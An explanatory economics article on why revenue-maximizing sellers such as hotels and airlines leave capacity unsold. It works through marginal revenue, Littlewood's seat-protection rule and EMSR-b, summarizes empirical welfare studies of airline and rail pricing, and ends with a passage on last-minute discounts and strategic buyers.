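# How revenue-optimizing objectives lead sellers to hold back capacity

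## What withholding is and when it pays

Withholding means keeping usable capacity unsold, even though some buyer would pay more than it costs to supply, because selling it would lower the seller's total earnings. The capacity may be a hotel room, an airline seat, a flat or the output of a power station. The seller can add little capacity at short notice and can't recover the income from time left unsold, such as a night when a hotel room stands empty. Many sellers in this position cut the price until no capacity is left, but a seller who maximizes revenue or profit sometimes earns more by leaving some of it idle. Software now makes many of these decisions. Airlines handed them to computers in the 1980s, hotels and landlords followed, and developers have begun to train or instruct AI systems to earn money in markets.

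### A hotel with 150 rooms

Suppose a hotel has 150 rooms and, for simplicity, one more guest costs it nothing. Demand for a given night is p = 200 − q, where p is the price in dollars at which the manager can sell q rooms. One guest would pay up to $199, the next up to $198, and so on, but everybody pays the same posted price.

Revenue is then q(200 − q). Filling all 150 rooms requires a price of $50 and earns the hotel $7,500. Selling 100 rooms at $100 earns $10,000, the most any single price can earn. So a manager whose only goal is revenue leaves 50 rooms empty, even with an accurate forecast and no agreement with a rival hotel.

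The guests who would have taken those 50 rooms value them at anything from $50 to just under $100, or $75 on average. Since hosting them costs nothing, leaving the rooms empty loses $3,750 of value. Economists call this deadweight loss, the value lost when a worthwhile sale does not happen. Guests' consumer surplus, meaning what they would have been willing to pay minus what they paid, is $11,250 in the full hotel and $5,000 in the hotel with empty rooms. Of that $6,250 difference, $2,500 goes to the hotel as extra revenue, and the other $3,750 is the deadweight loss.

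### The marginal revenue rule

To sell a 101st room, the manager has to lower the price from $100 to $99, and the other 100 guests get the lower price too. The new guest brings in $99 and the others pay $100 less in total, so revenue falls by $1. Marginal revenue is the change in total revenue from selling one more unit, including the loss from the lower price on units that would have sold anyway.

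The general formula takes two steps. Revenue is p × q, so its rate of change as q grows is p + q(dp/dq), where dp/dq is the (negative) slope of the demand line. Now write e for the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one percent. In symbols e = −(dq/dp)(p/q), which makes q(dp/dq) equal to −p/e. Hence:

Marginal revenue = p(1 − 1/e)

Another sale adds to revenue when e is above 1 and reduces it when e is below 1. The seller can therefore tell whether selling the last units raises revenue by measuring the elasticity at the price that would just fill the house. In the 150-room hotel that price is $50, the elasticity is 50/150, or one third, and marginal revenue is 50 × (1 − 3) = −$100. Filling the last rooms costs the hotel about $100 each in lost revenue. Saylor Academy's textbook *Chapter 15 Monopoly* concludes that a monopolist sells only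 where demand is elastic. It adds an absurd limiting case in which demand is inelastic at every price and the best quantity is no more than a single molecule of the product.

If elasticity is below 1 at the fill-the-house price, withholding some rooms always raises revenue. Withholding can also raise revenue when elasticity is above 1. Suppose ten guests would pay $1,000 each and 140 would pay $50. Demand is extremely elastic near $50, since a small price increase drives away nearly everyone, yet the hotel earns $10,000 from ten guests at $1,000 and only $7,500 from all 150 at $50. An elasticity above 1 rules out a gain from withholding only if marginal revenue falls steadily as sales grow, which is the usual assumption.

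Whether a seller withholds depends on capacity as well as demand. In *Optimal Dynamic Pricing of Inventories with Stochastic Demand over Finite Horizons* (1994), Gallego and van Ryzin solved the pricing problem of a seller with a fixed stock, a deadline and costs that are already sunk. When demand is predictable, the seller should charge the higher of two prices, the one at which revenue peaks and the "run-out price" at which the stock just sells out. For the hotel, revenue peaks at $100. With 150 rooms the run-out price is $50, so the manager charges $100 and 50 rooms stay empty. With only 80 rooms the run-out price is $120, so the manager charges $120, fills every room and earns $9,600. A high price is therefore poor evidence of withholding, because the smaller hotel charges more than the larger one but holds no rooms back.

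Gallego and van Ryzin also let customers arrive at random. They proved that, as long as the demand curve stays the same over time, the best price never drops below the price at which revenue peaks, however many units remain and however close the deadline. In one of their examples, customers would buy ten units on average at that revenue-peak price. Doubling the stock from 10 to 20 raises the best expected revenue only from 9.46 to 10.00 times that price, and about half of the larger stock stays unsold.

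Random demand also leaves rooms empty that the hotel did not mean to withhold. *A Hotel Capacity Utilization Model* (1995) finds that a monopoly hotel facing uncertain demand always picks a price at which it expects spare rooms. Some of those rooms are empty because fewer guests came than the manager hoped, and we cannot tell them apart from rooms that the price kept empty by looking at the occupancy rate alone. In the same model, the hotel also has a reason to cut its rates sharply for a customer who offers certain demand.

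### Sellers too small to move the price

If the 150 rooms were divided among 15 owners with ten rooms each, and the demand line stayed the same, the price with every room on sale would be $50. If one owner closed one room, the price would rise to $51. That owner would gain $1 on each of the nine remaining rooms but lose $50 on the closed one, for a net loss of $41. An owner too small to move the price faces infinitely elastic demand, so its marginal revenue equals the price. Such an owner never withholds a room as long as the price covers the cost of hosting a guest.

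Withholding requires market power, the ability to raise the market price by selling less. How large an owner must be to profit from it depends on the slope of the demand line. An owner of k rooms who closes one gains $1 on each of the other k − 1 rooms and loses $50 on the closed one, so closing a room becomes profitable at 52 rooms, about a third of the city. If each missing room raised the price by $5 instead of $1, an owner with 12 rooms, or 8% of the total, would already profit. Market share alone is therefore a weak guide to market power. Saylor Academy gives the example of Porsche, which has a small share of the car market but considerable power over its prices. The same arithmetic applies to firms that own several power plants, as some did in California in 2000 and 2001.

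### Charging different guests different prices

So far every guest has paid the same price. Suppose instead that the hotel can sell its last 50 rooms separately, at $50, to guests who would not pay $100, while the first 100 guests still pay $100. Revenue rises to $12,500, the hotel is full and the deadweight loss is zero. The hotel held rooms back only because selling them lowered the price of all the others, which no longer happens. Charging different customers different prices for the same thing is called price discrimination, and it can reduce withholding for this reason.

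Buyers do not necessarily share in the gain. *A Brief History of Revenue Management and Pricing*, an essay from the operations research society INFORMS, describes an extreme case from the economist Arthur Pigou, in which a clairvoyant monopolist charges each customer the most that customer would pay. In the example, the monopolist fills all 150 rooms and collects $18,750, but the guests keep no surplus.

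Real sellers have to tell groups of customers apart, at least roughly, and keep the cheap offer from people who would pay more. Airlines long did this by requiring a Saturday-night stay for cheap fares, because business travellers like to be home at the weekend. Saylor Academy gives the example of someone from Dallas who has to work in Los Angeles two weeks running. Two ordinary round trips cost about $2,000. The same four flights, ticketed so that each round trip spanned a weekend, cost less than $500. The restriction had nothing to do with the cost of flying, and a passenger who understood it could get round it.

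Leaks of this kind can lead the manager to leave rooms empty again. Each regular guest who finds the hotel's $50 rate costs it $50. The separate sale added $2,500 to revenue, so the gain is gone once 50 of the 100 regulars have found the cheap rate. If more of them do, the manager earns more by withdrawing the offer and leaving the rooms empty. Reece and Sobel (2000), in *Diagrammatic Approach to Capacity-Constrained Price Discrimination*, describe the short-run problem of airlines and hotels as dividing a fixed number of units among customers rather than choosing how much to produce. That description fits a busy night, but on a slack night the manager still has to decide how many rooms to sell, and the answer depends on how well the hotel can keep its two groups of guests apart.

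### Revenue and profit are different targets

If serving a guest costs nothing, maximizing revenue also maximizes profit. Zero cost is a fair approximation for a seat on a plane that will fly anyway, a worse one for a hotel that has to clean the room, and a bad one for a gas-fired power plant. Suppose each guest costs the 150-room hotel $40. All 150 rooms are still worth filling, because the 150th guest values the stay at $50.

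| Manager's goal | Rooms sold | Price | Revenue | Profit | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 80 | $120 | $9,600 | $6,400 | $3,150 |
| Highest revenue | 100 | $100 | $10,000 | $6,000 | $1,750 |
| Fill every room worth filling | 150 | $50 | $7,500 | $1,500 | $0 |

A profit-maximizing seller stops when marginal revenue falls to the marginal cost of $40 per room. A seller that maximizes only revenue ignores that cost and keeps selling until marginal revenue reaches zero. It therefore leaves 50 rooms empty, compared with 70 for the profit maximizer, and wastes slightly more than half as much value.

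Even so, revenue is not a good target in general. If the cost rises to $120 per guest, the revenue maximizer still sells 100 rooms at $100 and loses $20 on each. Twenty of those rooms go to people who value the stay at less than it costs to provide. A seller who ignores costs will withhold less than a profit maximizer when guests are cheap to serve, but will sell too many rooms when they are expensive to serve.

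### Physical withholding, economic withholding and reserves

The manager can keep 50 rooms empty by closing a floor or by listing them at a price nobody will pay. Electricity regulators have separate names for these two methods. *Competition in Wholesale Electric Power Markets* (Fox-Penner, Taylor and colleagues, 2002) quotes the definitions that the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued in November 2001. A supplier withholds physically when it doesn't offer output even though the market price exceeds the full cost of producing it. It withholds economically when it offers output at a price above both that cost and the market price, so that the output goes unsold. Ontario's grid operator, IESO (2020), likewise treats both as uses of market power. The two methods can have the same effect on the market price, but they leave different evidence. An investigator who suspects physical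 withholding looks at outage reports and maintenance records. One who suspects economic withholding has to compare the seller's offers with a good estimate of its costs.

Much of the disagreement is about that estimate. Fox-Penner and colleagues, all consultants at The Brattle Group, objected that FERC's standard would stop good and necessary conduct as well as bad. They wanted regulators to presume that a price was lawful if it exceeded marginal cost by no more than a set margin of at least about ten percent. Marginal cost is difficult to estimate partly because the cost of selling a unit today can include the lost chance to sell it for more tomorrow.

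Reserved capacity is capacity that a seller refuses one buyer because another who values it more may come later. Suppose a hotel has one room left, a guest offers $50 for it, and there is a 60% chance that someone willing to pay $100 will call before the evening. Waiting is worth $60 on average, so the manager should turn down the $50. The room stays empty on 40% of such nights, but over many nights it produces more value than if the manager always took the first offer, and society gains as well as the hotel.

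Van Ryzin and Talluri (2005), in *An Introduction to Revenue Management*, define the displacement cost of a unit of capacity as the future revenue a seller can expect to lose by using that unit now. The seller should accept a booking only if it pays more than that. Littlewood's rule, which airlines use to decide how many seats to keep for late travellers, applies this idea.

One test for telling a reserve from withholding is whether a very small seller would do the same. The owner of a single room would also hold it for the likely $100 guest, but would never leave it empty to prop up the price of other rooms. ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, draws a similar line in its *Guidance on the Application of REMIT*, which interprets the law against manipulation of wholesale energy markets. The guidance counts opportunity cost as part of marginal cost, so an operator that saves stored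 energy for a more valuable hour is not withholding merely because it asks a high price now. Regulators who find capacity held back then consider whether the company could influence the price and whether it had a legitimate technical, regulatory or economic reason. ACER states that withholding does not automatically break the law and that high prices are allowed when they reflect fair competition.

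This distinction is hard to apply because displacement cost is a forecast, usually made by the seller. A company with market power can describe a withheld unit as a reserve, and an outsider would need the company's own demand data, or something close to it, to disprove this.

### Yield management

Yield management, also called revenue management, is the software and methods used to decide how much of a fixed capacity to sell, to whom, when and at what price. It began with airlines, which studied overbooking in the 1960s, and grew rapidly after the US Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 let them set their own fares. People Express, a low-cost airline, started flying in 1981 at fares 50% to 70% below those of the major carriers. Robert Crandall, an executive at American Airlines, saw that many of its flights left with empty seats, which could be filled at almost no extra cost. American sold these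 "surplus seats" cheaply to people who booked well ahead and accepted a minimum stay, and in the 1980s it built a system called DINAMO to decide how many to release on each flight.

Van Ryzin and Talluri recount that People Express made $60 million in 1984 and lost more than $160 million in 1986, the year its owners sold it. American Airlines estimated that it gained $1.4 billion from yield management over three years. Hotels, car rental firms and cruise lines adopted the methods, followed by clothing retailers and sellers of gas pipeline capacity. According to *A Brief History of Revenue Management and Pricing*, online marketplaces have changed the field again since the 2010s, from managing one seller's demand to matching buyers and sellers across a platform.

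American's discount fares filled seats that would otherwise have flown empty, much as the $50 rate fills the hotel's last 50 rooms. American also used DINAMO to turn discount passengers away from flights that still had free seats, saving those seats for business travellers who booked late.

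## Airline seats kept for late travellers

### Three departments and one price

Three departments at an airline together determine how many seats it saves for late bookers. Network planners decide which routes to fly, how often and with how large a plane, usually long before departure. The pricing department then files a set of fares, each with its own conditions. *The Welfare Effects of Dynamic Pricing* (Williams, 2021) gives the example of Alaska Airlines, which filed one-way economy fares of $174.60, $189.60 and $217.60 for people who bought at least 14 days ahead, and $334 with no such deadline. Tickets with broadly similar conditions belong to the same fare class, which the airline marks with a letter such as L, Q or Y.

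The revenue management department forecasts demand for each flight. A program uses the forecast, the fares and the number of seats to limit how many tickets customers can buy in each fare class. Once the cheapest class reaches its limit, or its purchase deadline passes, customers see the next fare up. The price of a flight can therefore rise several times without anyone in the pricing department changing a fare.

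In *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (2021), Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues found this division of labour in job listings from all the major airlines, as well as cruise lines, hotel groups and car rental firms. Each department takes the others' decisions as given. Other departments have already set the fares and chosen the plane by the time the program runs, so it only calculates how many early customers to refuse.

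### Littlewood's rule

Ken Littlewood, who worked for the British airline BOAC, found the basic rule in 1972. Suppose leisure travellers book first, at a low fare L, and business travellers book later, at a high fare H. The airline has to choose a protection level y, the number of seats it will keep for business travellers, without knowing D, the number who will come.

Take the seats one at a time. Selling a seat to a leisure traveller now earns L for certain. Keeping it as the y-th protected seat earns H, but only if at least y business travellers turn up, so on average it earns H × P(D ≥ y), where P stands for probability. The first protected seat is almost sure to sell, and each further one is less likely to. The airline should go on protecting seats until the next one would earn no more than L on average. That happens where

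P(D ≥ y) = L/H

The left side is the chance that late travellers will need the last protected seat, and the right side is the ratio of the two fares. The size of the plane does not appear on either side, so an airline that switches to a larger plane should offer all the extra seats at the discount fare.

Suppose the fares are $400 and $100, and late demand follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 30 seats and a standard deviation of 10. The fare ratio is one quarter. Late demand has a one-in-four chance of exceeding its average by more than 0.67 standard deviations, or 6.7 seats, so the airline should protect about 37 seats. On a plane with 100 seats, it sells at most 63 at the discount fare.

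Some of the 37 seats will usually fly empty. If demand is normally distributed, the average number left over is σ[zΦ(z) + φ(z)], where σ is the standard deviation of demand, z is how many standard deviations the protection level is above average demand, and Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the height of the standard bell curve at z. Here z is 0.7, so the average is 10 × (0.7 × 0.758 + 0.312), or about 8 seats. On about one flight in four, late travellers fill the whole reserve and the airline may have to turn some away, while on other flights 15 or 20 seats stay empty.

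The airline could have protected only 30 seats, the number of late travellers it expects. On average, 4 of those seats would fly empty, and the airline could sell the 7 seats it no longer held back at $100 each. But it would more often run out of seats for people willing to pay $400, and its average revenue would be about $320 lower per flight.

### Why the eight empty seats may not be a loss

The airline turns down discount passengers before it knows which seats will be empty. The 37th protected seat has roughly a one-in-four chance of selling for $400, so keeping it is worth about as much as selling it for $100, and keeping each of the other 36 is worth more. Someone who owned only the 37th seat, and could sell it only after the other 36 had gone, would make the same choice, so the reserve passes the small-seller test from the previous section. If fares matched what travellers thought their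 trips were worth, protecting 37 seats would also maximize value to society, even though some might fly empty.

Fares only roughly match how much passengers value the trip. If the discount passengers whom the airline refuses value it at $200 and late travellers value it at $400, the ratio is one half, and the airline should protect 30 seats rather than 37. If late travellers value the trip at $800 and the discount passengers at $100, it should protect 41 or 42. An airline that follows Littlewood's rule can therefore hold back too many or too few seats from society's point of view, depending on how much surplus each group would have enjoyed.

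The $400 fare also affects how many seats go unsold, separately from the number of protected seats. A late traveller who would pay $250 stays home while the plane leaves with eight empty seats, even though carrying that person would by then cost the airline almost nothing. The airline is withholding capacity if it refuses the sale because a cheaper late fare would reduce what it earns from other late travellers. Littlewood's rule takes the two fares as given, so the number of protected seats can be right for those fares even when the late fare is too high. Airlines rarely sell leftover seats cheaply on the last day, partly because customers could learn to wait for the discount.

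### More than two fares

Littlewood's rule covers two fare classes, but airlines file a dozen or so fares for a flight. The usual extension is an approximate method called EMSR-b, for "expected marginal seat revenue", which goes back to Peter Belobaba's 1987 doctoral thesis at MIT. For each fare class, the method combines all the more expensive classes into one imaginary class. The demand for this class is the sum of their demands, and its fare is their average fare, weighted by expected demand. The method then applies Littlewood's rule to the two classes.

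The airline in the example might also sell a middle fare of $250, with an average demand of 20, a standard deviation of 10 and no correlation with demand at $400. The two higher fares together have an average demand of 50, a standard deviation of about 14 and an average fare of $340. The ratio of the $100 fare to that average is 0.29, so the program protects about 58 seats from sale at $100. The ratio of the $250 fare to the $400 fare is 250/400, so it protects about 27 seats for the $400 class. The airline therefore sells at most 42 seats on the 100-seat plane at $100, and keeps 27 of the other 58 for people paying full fare.

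EMSR-b treats all future demand as if it arrived at once, and ignores that the airline will run the program again tomorrow. An exact solution is not feasible to compute. Hortaçsu and colleagues calculate that even the smallest flights in their data have over 1.5 million possible seat allocations. If the airline could also choose between just two prices for each class, there would be more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

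### What happens if the fare cannot change

To find out how this affects travellers, Williams compared changing fares with a single fare for the whole booking period (uniform pricing). He tracked 12,119 flights over the last 60 days before departure, in 2012 and 2019, on US routes where only one airline flew nonstop. All of them started or ended in Boston, Portland (Oregon) or Seattle, and Alaska Airlines flew most of them. He collected daily fares and inferred bookings from changes in the airlines' online seat maps.

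Planes left 89% full on average, and about 16% of flights sold out. Fares roughly doubled over the 60 days before departure. Early in that period, they tended to rise after a booking and to stay the same or fall when nobody booked, as expected if the airline was revising the value of its remaining seats. In the last three weeks, fares rose sharply whether or not anyone had booked, which suggests that the airlines were charging late customers more because those customers were willing to pay more.

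Williams then built a model of an airline with a fixed number of seats to sell by a deadline. Each day a random number of travellers arrives, some "business" and some "leisure", with business travellers caring less about price. Every traveller buys at once or leaves. The airline sets each day's fare to maximize its expected revenue from that day until departure. Williams estimated that business travellers make up about 10% of early arrivals and close to 80% of the last ones. He used the estimated demand to simulate 100,000 flights per route under three pricing policies.

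| Averages per flight | Fare responds to date and bookings | Fare schedule fixed in advance | One fare throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | $243 | $244 | $220 |
| Seats filled | 87.6% | 83.6% | 84.9% |
| Flights sold out | 18.7% | 22.2% | 29.4% |
| Revenue | $10,700 | $10,400 | $9,900 |
| Leisure travellers' surplus | $2,200 | $2,100 | $2,000 |
| Business travellers' surplus | $6,500 | $6,400 | $7,400 |
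| Total welfare | $19,500 | $18,900 | $19,200 |

The single fare is lower on average, but it leads to both more empty seats and more sold-out flights. An airline that must choose one fare wants revenue from business travellers who book late, so it sets the fare too high for many leisure travellers who book early. It therefore saves too many seats, even though it hasn't formally reserved any. If few late travellers then want the flight, the airline can't cut the fare to fill it. On a busy flight, the same fare is too low, so the seats sell out before late travellers book.

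Dynamic pricing, in which fares change with the date and bookings, raises the share of seats filled by 2.7 percentage points and revenue by 7.6%. Leisure travellers gain, but business travellers lose 13.3% of their surplus because the higher late fares outweigh their better chance of getting a seat. Overall consumer surplus falls by 6.3%, while total welfare, which is consumer surplus plus the airline's revenue, rises by about 1%.

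Dynamic pricing lets the airline charge late customers more and also react to how a flight is selling. The fixed schedule in the middle column allows only the first, and it fills the fewest seats and yields the lowest total welfare of the three policies. The gain for society therefore depends on the airline's freedom to cut the fare on a flight that sells slowly and raise it on one that sells fast. But Williams attributes about two thirds of the airline's extra revenue to charging more when willingness to pay is higher, and only one third to reacting to bookings. Dynamic pricing raised total welfare on 15 routes and lowered it on 7, and it did worst where the extra revenue came mainly from late travellers' willingness to pay.

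Williams also simulated an airline that prices each day's seats as if it could never sell them later. Fares fall by nearly 30%, but the airline sells only 3.5% more seats. Leisure travellers buy 17.8% more tickets and business travellers buy 41.9% fewer, because many business travellers find the flight full when they try to book. Holding seats back therefore reduces total sales only slightly and mainly changes who flies.

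### How far fares fall short of the best use of the seats

*Price Discrimination in International Airline Markets* (Aryal, Murry and Williams, 2022) used a stricter benchmark than a single fare. It compared actual pricing with the first best, which is the total value the same seats would produce if they always went to the people who valued them most. The data came from a US government survey of international passengers from 2009 to 2011, which recorded when people bought their tickets, what they paid and why they were travelling. The sample covered 224 routes on which one airline, or two partners with antitrust immunity, faced little nonstop competition. An average leisure traveller was willing to pay $392 one way for an economy seat, and an average business traveller $537.

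Current pricing achieved about 77% of the first best. Of the shortfall, 87% arose because airlines cannot see how much each traveller values a seat, and 13% because they do not know how many travellers will come, which is the problem that leaves Littlewood's eight seats empty.

Aryal and colleagues find that most of the loss occurs early in the booking period, when airlines sell too many seats and leave too few for late travellers who value them more. They study airlines that change their fares, and compare them with an ideal that no seller could reach without knowing how much each traveller values a seat. Their finding does not contradict Williams, who found that an airline saves too many seats when it cannot change its fare.

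If airlines could tell business travellers from leisure travellers, total welfare would rise, but business travellers would be worse off. Airlines could also deal with hidden valuations by holding a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, in which each winner pays the value that other bidders lose by not getting the seat. In the model, holding such an auction in each period doubles consumer surplus compared with current pricing. Requiring the same price for economy and first class hardly changes total welfare.

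### Busy trains and quiet trains

Railways also sell this way, and the effect on travellers depends on how busy the service is. In *A Welfare Assessment of Revenue Management Systems*, Dupuis, Ivaldi and Pouyet (2015) simulated bookings on trains and planes with 200 to 400 seats. They had no booking records, so they set customers' sensitivity to price to match published estimates, mostly for rail. In their model, at most one customer arrives in each short period, and the seller sets its prices by working backwards from the departure date. They compared this pricing with the best fixed price.

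With identical customers and low demand, revenue management gives the same result as the best fixed price. The seller expects to have seats left whatever it does, so it has no reason to change that price. With high demand, revenue management raises profit by about 1% and consumer surplus by 2% to 3%, because the seller fills more seats.

A second simulation models business and leisure travellers choosing between a rush-hour train and an off-peak one. When the seller expects only 400 potential customers, revenue management raises profit by 13.7% and lowers business travellers' surplus by 14.5%. Leisure travellers' surplus rises about sixfold, but from almost nothing, because the best fixed price was too high for most of them. With 1,800 potential customers, profit rises by 1.3% and business travellers' surplus by 1.7%, with no statistically significant change for leisure travellers. Dupuis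 and colleagues conclude that revenue management generally raises welfare, but their results clearly support this only at high demand. At low demand, whether welfare rises depends on how one weighs business travellers' loss against the gains to the seller and leisure travellers.

The result also depends on a reasonably accurate forecast. When the simulated seller misjudges how many customers will come, flexible prices protect its profit even more, but consumer surplus falls by 1% to 2% in some cases. A seller that expects too many customers keeps prices too high for too long and loses early buyers.

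### An airline that inflates its own forecasts

In all three studies so far, the seller sets the price that is best for it. Hortaçsu and colleagues checked this against the internal records of a large, unnamed US airline. They had two years of data on about 300,000 flights and 470 domestic routes, including bookings, website searches, fare menus, demand forecasts and the code of the program that allocates seats.

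The program is based on EMSR-b and has hardly changed in 25 years. It handles each flight separately, without accounting for competitors' fares or the airline's other flights on the same route that day. When a plane has plenty of seats, the program opens the lowest fare on the menu, whatever that fare is.

That default matters because the pricing department files very low fares. According to the revenue management department's models, demand at the lowest filed fare had an elasticity below 1 in 98% of cases. Under the marginal revenue rule, selling another seat at such a fare reduces total revenue. So when seats are plentiful, this airline tends to sell too many of them at low fares to maximize revenue, rather than holding them back.

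Revenue management analysts know about the problem but cannot change the fare menu. Instead, they inflate their demand forecasts so that the program protects more seats and closes the cheap classes sooner. The forecasts exceed actual bookings by 15% on average, by nearly 25% early in the booking period and by 8% near departure. In the two-fare example, raising the forecast of late demand from 30 to 36 would raise the protection level from 37 seats to 43, and the number of protected seats that fly empty from 8 to about 13. Even after the analysts' adjustments, 38% of the airline's flights had fares at which the elasticity was below 1.

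The program also allocated seats to fares that no longer existed in about 12% of observations. Because the fare menu has gaps between prices, a change of more than $100 in the estimated value of a seat changed its price only about one time in five.

To test whether the airline would earn more by fixing either department's input, Hortaçsu and colleagues made a separate estimate of demand from searches and bookings and simulated several changes. The table shows two of them, with the outcome under the airline's actual practice set at 100. The second row covers only routes with at most two flights a day.

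| Simulated change | Leisure surplus | Business surplus | Seats sold | Revenue | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove fares that the airline's models rate as too low | 59.8 | 98.7 | 76.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| One optimizer with unbiased forecasts | 108.1 | 76.7 | 97.8 | 114.3 | 94.3 |

Removing the low fares cuts sales by almost a quarter and lowers revenue. Those fares are too low according to biased models, so by removing them the pricing department would be fitting its menu to a wrong forecast. Revenue management, acting alone, would have to raise its already inflated forecasts by more than 50% to increase revenue by less than 1%. Each department's distorted choice is close to the best it can make given what the other does.

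Replacing the airline's whole muddled pricing arrangement with one competent optimizer raises revenue by 14%. Early fares fall and late fares rise steeply, so leisure travellers gain and business travellers lose almost a quarter of their surplus. Total welfare, which counts both travellers and the airline, drops by about 6%. The version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (2024), also finds lower welfare under the single optimizer than under the airline's actual practice.

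This weakens the earlier estimates, which rest partly on the assumption that the observed fares were optimal. Williams, who also co-wrote the study of the large airline, used that assumption to estimate demand because he had no data on people who looked at a fare and did not buy. Aryal and colleagues made the same assumption. Under the marginal revenue rule, it rules out elasticities below 1. Applied to the large airline, it gives an average elasticity close to 4, while the estimate from search and booking data is close to 1. The logic of Williams's finding about the single fare does not depend on exact numbers, but a net welfare gain of 1% is small compared with an error of that size. An airline's prices and empty seats alone do not show what a true revenue maximizer would do.

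### When another airline has seats too

The airline studies above estimate welfare on routes with one dominant seller. On a route with a rival, an airline that refuses a cheap booking may lose the passenger to the rival, and it does not get all the benefit of having a seat available later. Betancourt, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Price Competition with Capacity Constraints*, show that airlines can then set fares too low and sell seats too quickly, so that both they and their passengers would be better off if the airlines could commit to higher fares. They call this the Bertrand scarcity trap, after the economist whose model of price competition it extends.

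*Dynamic Price Competition* (Hortaçsu, Öry and Williams, 2022) used data from competing US airlines to estimate that dynamic pricing sold more seats than uniform pricing but lowered total welfare. Williams had found that dynamic pricing on monopoly routes sold more seats and slightly raised welfare. Selling more seats is therefore not a reliable sign that they are going to better use. A later revision of the paper finds that heuristics modelled on the large airline's internal rules raise revenue by 4% to 5% and consumer surplus by about 3% compared with ideal competitive pricing, so the cruder method again does better.

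### Seats that never reach the booking system

The empirical studies take the flight schedule and the size of the plane as given. Williams, for example, studies how the airline prices the seats still unsold 60 days before departure. He had some grounds for treating capacity as fixed, since changes of aircraft in his data were unrelated to how full the flights were. But an airline can also keep fares up by using a smaller plane or running fewer flights, and the seats it withholds this way never appear in a booking record. Similarly, the occupancy rate of the 80-room hotel in the previous section would not show whether the owner had built so few rooms to keep the price up. An average load of 89% therefore does not rule out that airlines limit capacity to keep fares up.

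Holding capacity fixed also limits the comparison between pricing policies. If dynamic pricing earns 7.6% more per flight, an airline may add flights, and the 1% figure omits what travellers would gain from them. If a regulator imposed uniform pricing, the airline might drop its least profitable flights. Williams's welfare figures exclude the fixed cost of flying, so they don't show whether an extra flight would be worth its cost to society.

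In one simulation by Dupuis and colleagues, two sellers first chose how many seats to offer and then competed on price. Consumer surplus was twice as high as under a monopoly, while the sellers' surplus was only slightly lower. This suggests that the choice of capacity can matter more to travellers than the choice between fixed and flexible fares. Researchers need to look at flight schedules to test this on real airlines, because a flight that an airline decides not to run leaves no empty seats to count.

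## Why airlines avoid last-minute discounts, and how they trim schedules

Airlines often let unsold seats fly empty rather than discount them the evening before departure. A seat is worthless once the plane has left, so an airline would earn more that night by selling its unsold seats at almost any price. Whether refusing to discount is profitable depends on who would buy the cheap seats.

### One flight, with and without a last-day sale

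Suppose a plane has 100 seats. Sixty travellers value a seat at $300 and another 60 value one at $100. If the airline charges $300 and never discounts, it sells 60 seats and earns $18,000. Forty seats fly empty although 40 people would have paid $100 each for them, so the deadweight loss is $4,000.

Now suppose the airline sells its leftover seats at $100 on the last day, and everybody expects this. A traveller who values the trip at $300 can buy early or wait for the sale. If this traveller waits while the other 59 buy, 41 seats remain and 61 people want them, so the chance of getting one is about 67%. A $100 seat would leave the traveller $200 better off, so waiting is worth about $134 on average. The traveller will therefore pay at most about $166 to buy early. The airline fills the plane and earns roughly $9,900 from early buyers and $4,000 from the sale. The total of $13,900 is about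 $4,100 less than it would have earned by leaving 40 seats empty.

If the first 60 travellers cannot wait for a lower fare, perhaps because they have meetings to arrange, the airline fills the plane by selling 60 seats at $300 and 40 at $100, and earns $22,000.

Between these extremes, the airline could keep the early fare at $300 and accept that some of the sixty will wait for the sale. Each person who waits pays $100 instead of $300, reducing the $22,000 in revenue by $200. The sale still earns more than a no-discount policy as long as fewer than 20 of the sixty wait.

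### Promising not to discount

The airline wants travellers to believe it never discounts. But once sixty people have paid $300, it can earn another $4,000 by discounting after all, and travellers who expect this won't believe the promise. The economist Ronald Coase described an extreme form of this problem in 1972. *Strategic Capacity Rationing to Induce Early Purchases* (Liu and van Ryzin, 2008) recounts his argument that a monopolist selling a durable good can end up charging no more than marginal cost, because buyers foresee every future price cut and wait for it.

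A deadline gives the seller some protection. *Managing Strategic Buyers* (2009) analyses a monopolist who posts prices up to a deadline but cannot commit to them in advance. With one unit and a few buyers, the seller asks for more than anyone will pay until the deadline, then drops to a price that is still above marginal cost. With many buyers, the price falls continuously, as in a Dutch auction.

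Selling the same thing repeatedly also helps, because breaking a promise then reduces later revenue. In the 100-seat example, a surprise sale earns the airline an extra $4,000 once. If travellers then expect a sale on every later flight, the airline loses about $4,100 on each of those flights. A program set to maximize revenue on tonight's flight would run the sale, while one set to maximize revenue over a whole season would leave the seats empty if it accounted for what customers learn.

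*Strategic Management of Distressed Inventory*, by Gallego, Phillips and Şahin, models this kind of learning. Customers in the model judge their chance of finding a discounted item from earlier seasons. If every customer is willing to wait and the seller knows demand, the seller does best with a single price and no markdowns. Markdowns can be worthwhile if some customers never wait or if demand is uncertain. In the paper's simulations, a seller whose customers never learn should clear all its leftover stock, but as customers learn faster, releasing only part of the stock can become the better choice.

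Department stores may have learned too late that discounts teach customers to wait. Gallego and colleagues cite figures showing that the average price paid there fell from 94% of list price in 1967 to 80% in 1997. European tour operators have a similar problem, since customers know that a tour may cost half the brochure price if they wait.

### Releasing only some of the empty seats

A seller can also run a sale that customers can't rely on. The fashion chain Zara deliberately keeps stock low so that customers buy a garment when they first see it. Liu and van Ryzin report analysts' estimates that less than 10% of Zara's stock goes unsold, compared with an industry average of almost 20%.

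Whether this works depends on how customers feel about risk. Suppose the airline in the example releases only some of its 40 spare seats at $100. Each extra seat brings in $100, but it also raises a waiting traveller's chance of getting a discounted seat by 1 in 61. If travellers care only about their average gain, that lowers the early fare by about $3.28 for each of 60 people, or $197 in total, so the airline should release none.

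Travellers who dislike risk will pay extra to avoid it. Liu and van Ryzin assume that a gain of x dollars is worth x^γ to a customer, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and a lower γ means a stronger dislike of risk. With γ = ½, a traveller buys early at price p if

√(300 − p) ≥ q√200

where q is the chance of getting a $100 seat by waiting. The highest fare the airline can charge early is therefore 300 − 200q². If it sells 15 of the spare seats at $100, then q is 16/61, or 26%, and the early fare is $286. Revenue comes to about $18,700, which is more than the airline earns with no sale, and 25 seats still fly empty. Selling all 40 spare seats would reduce revenue to about $16,600.

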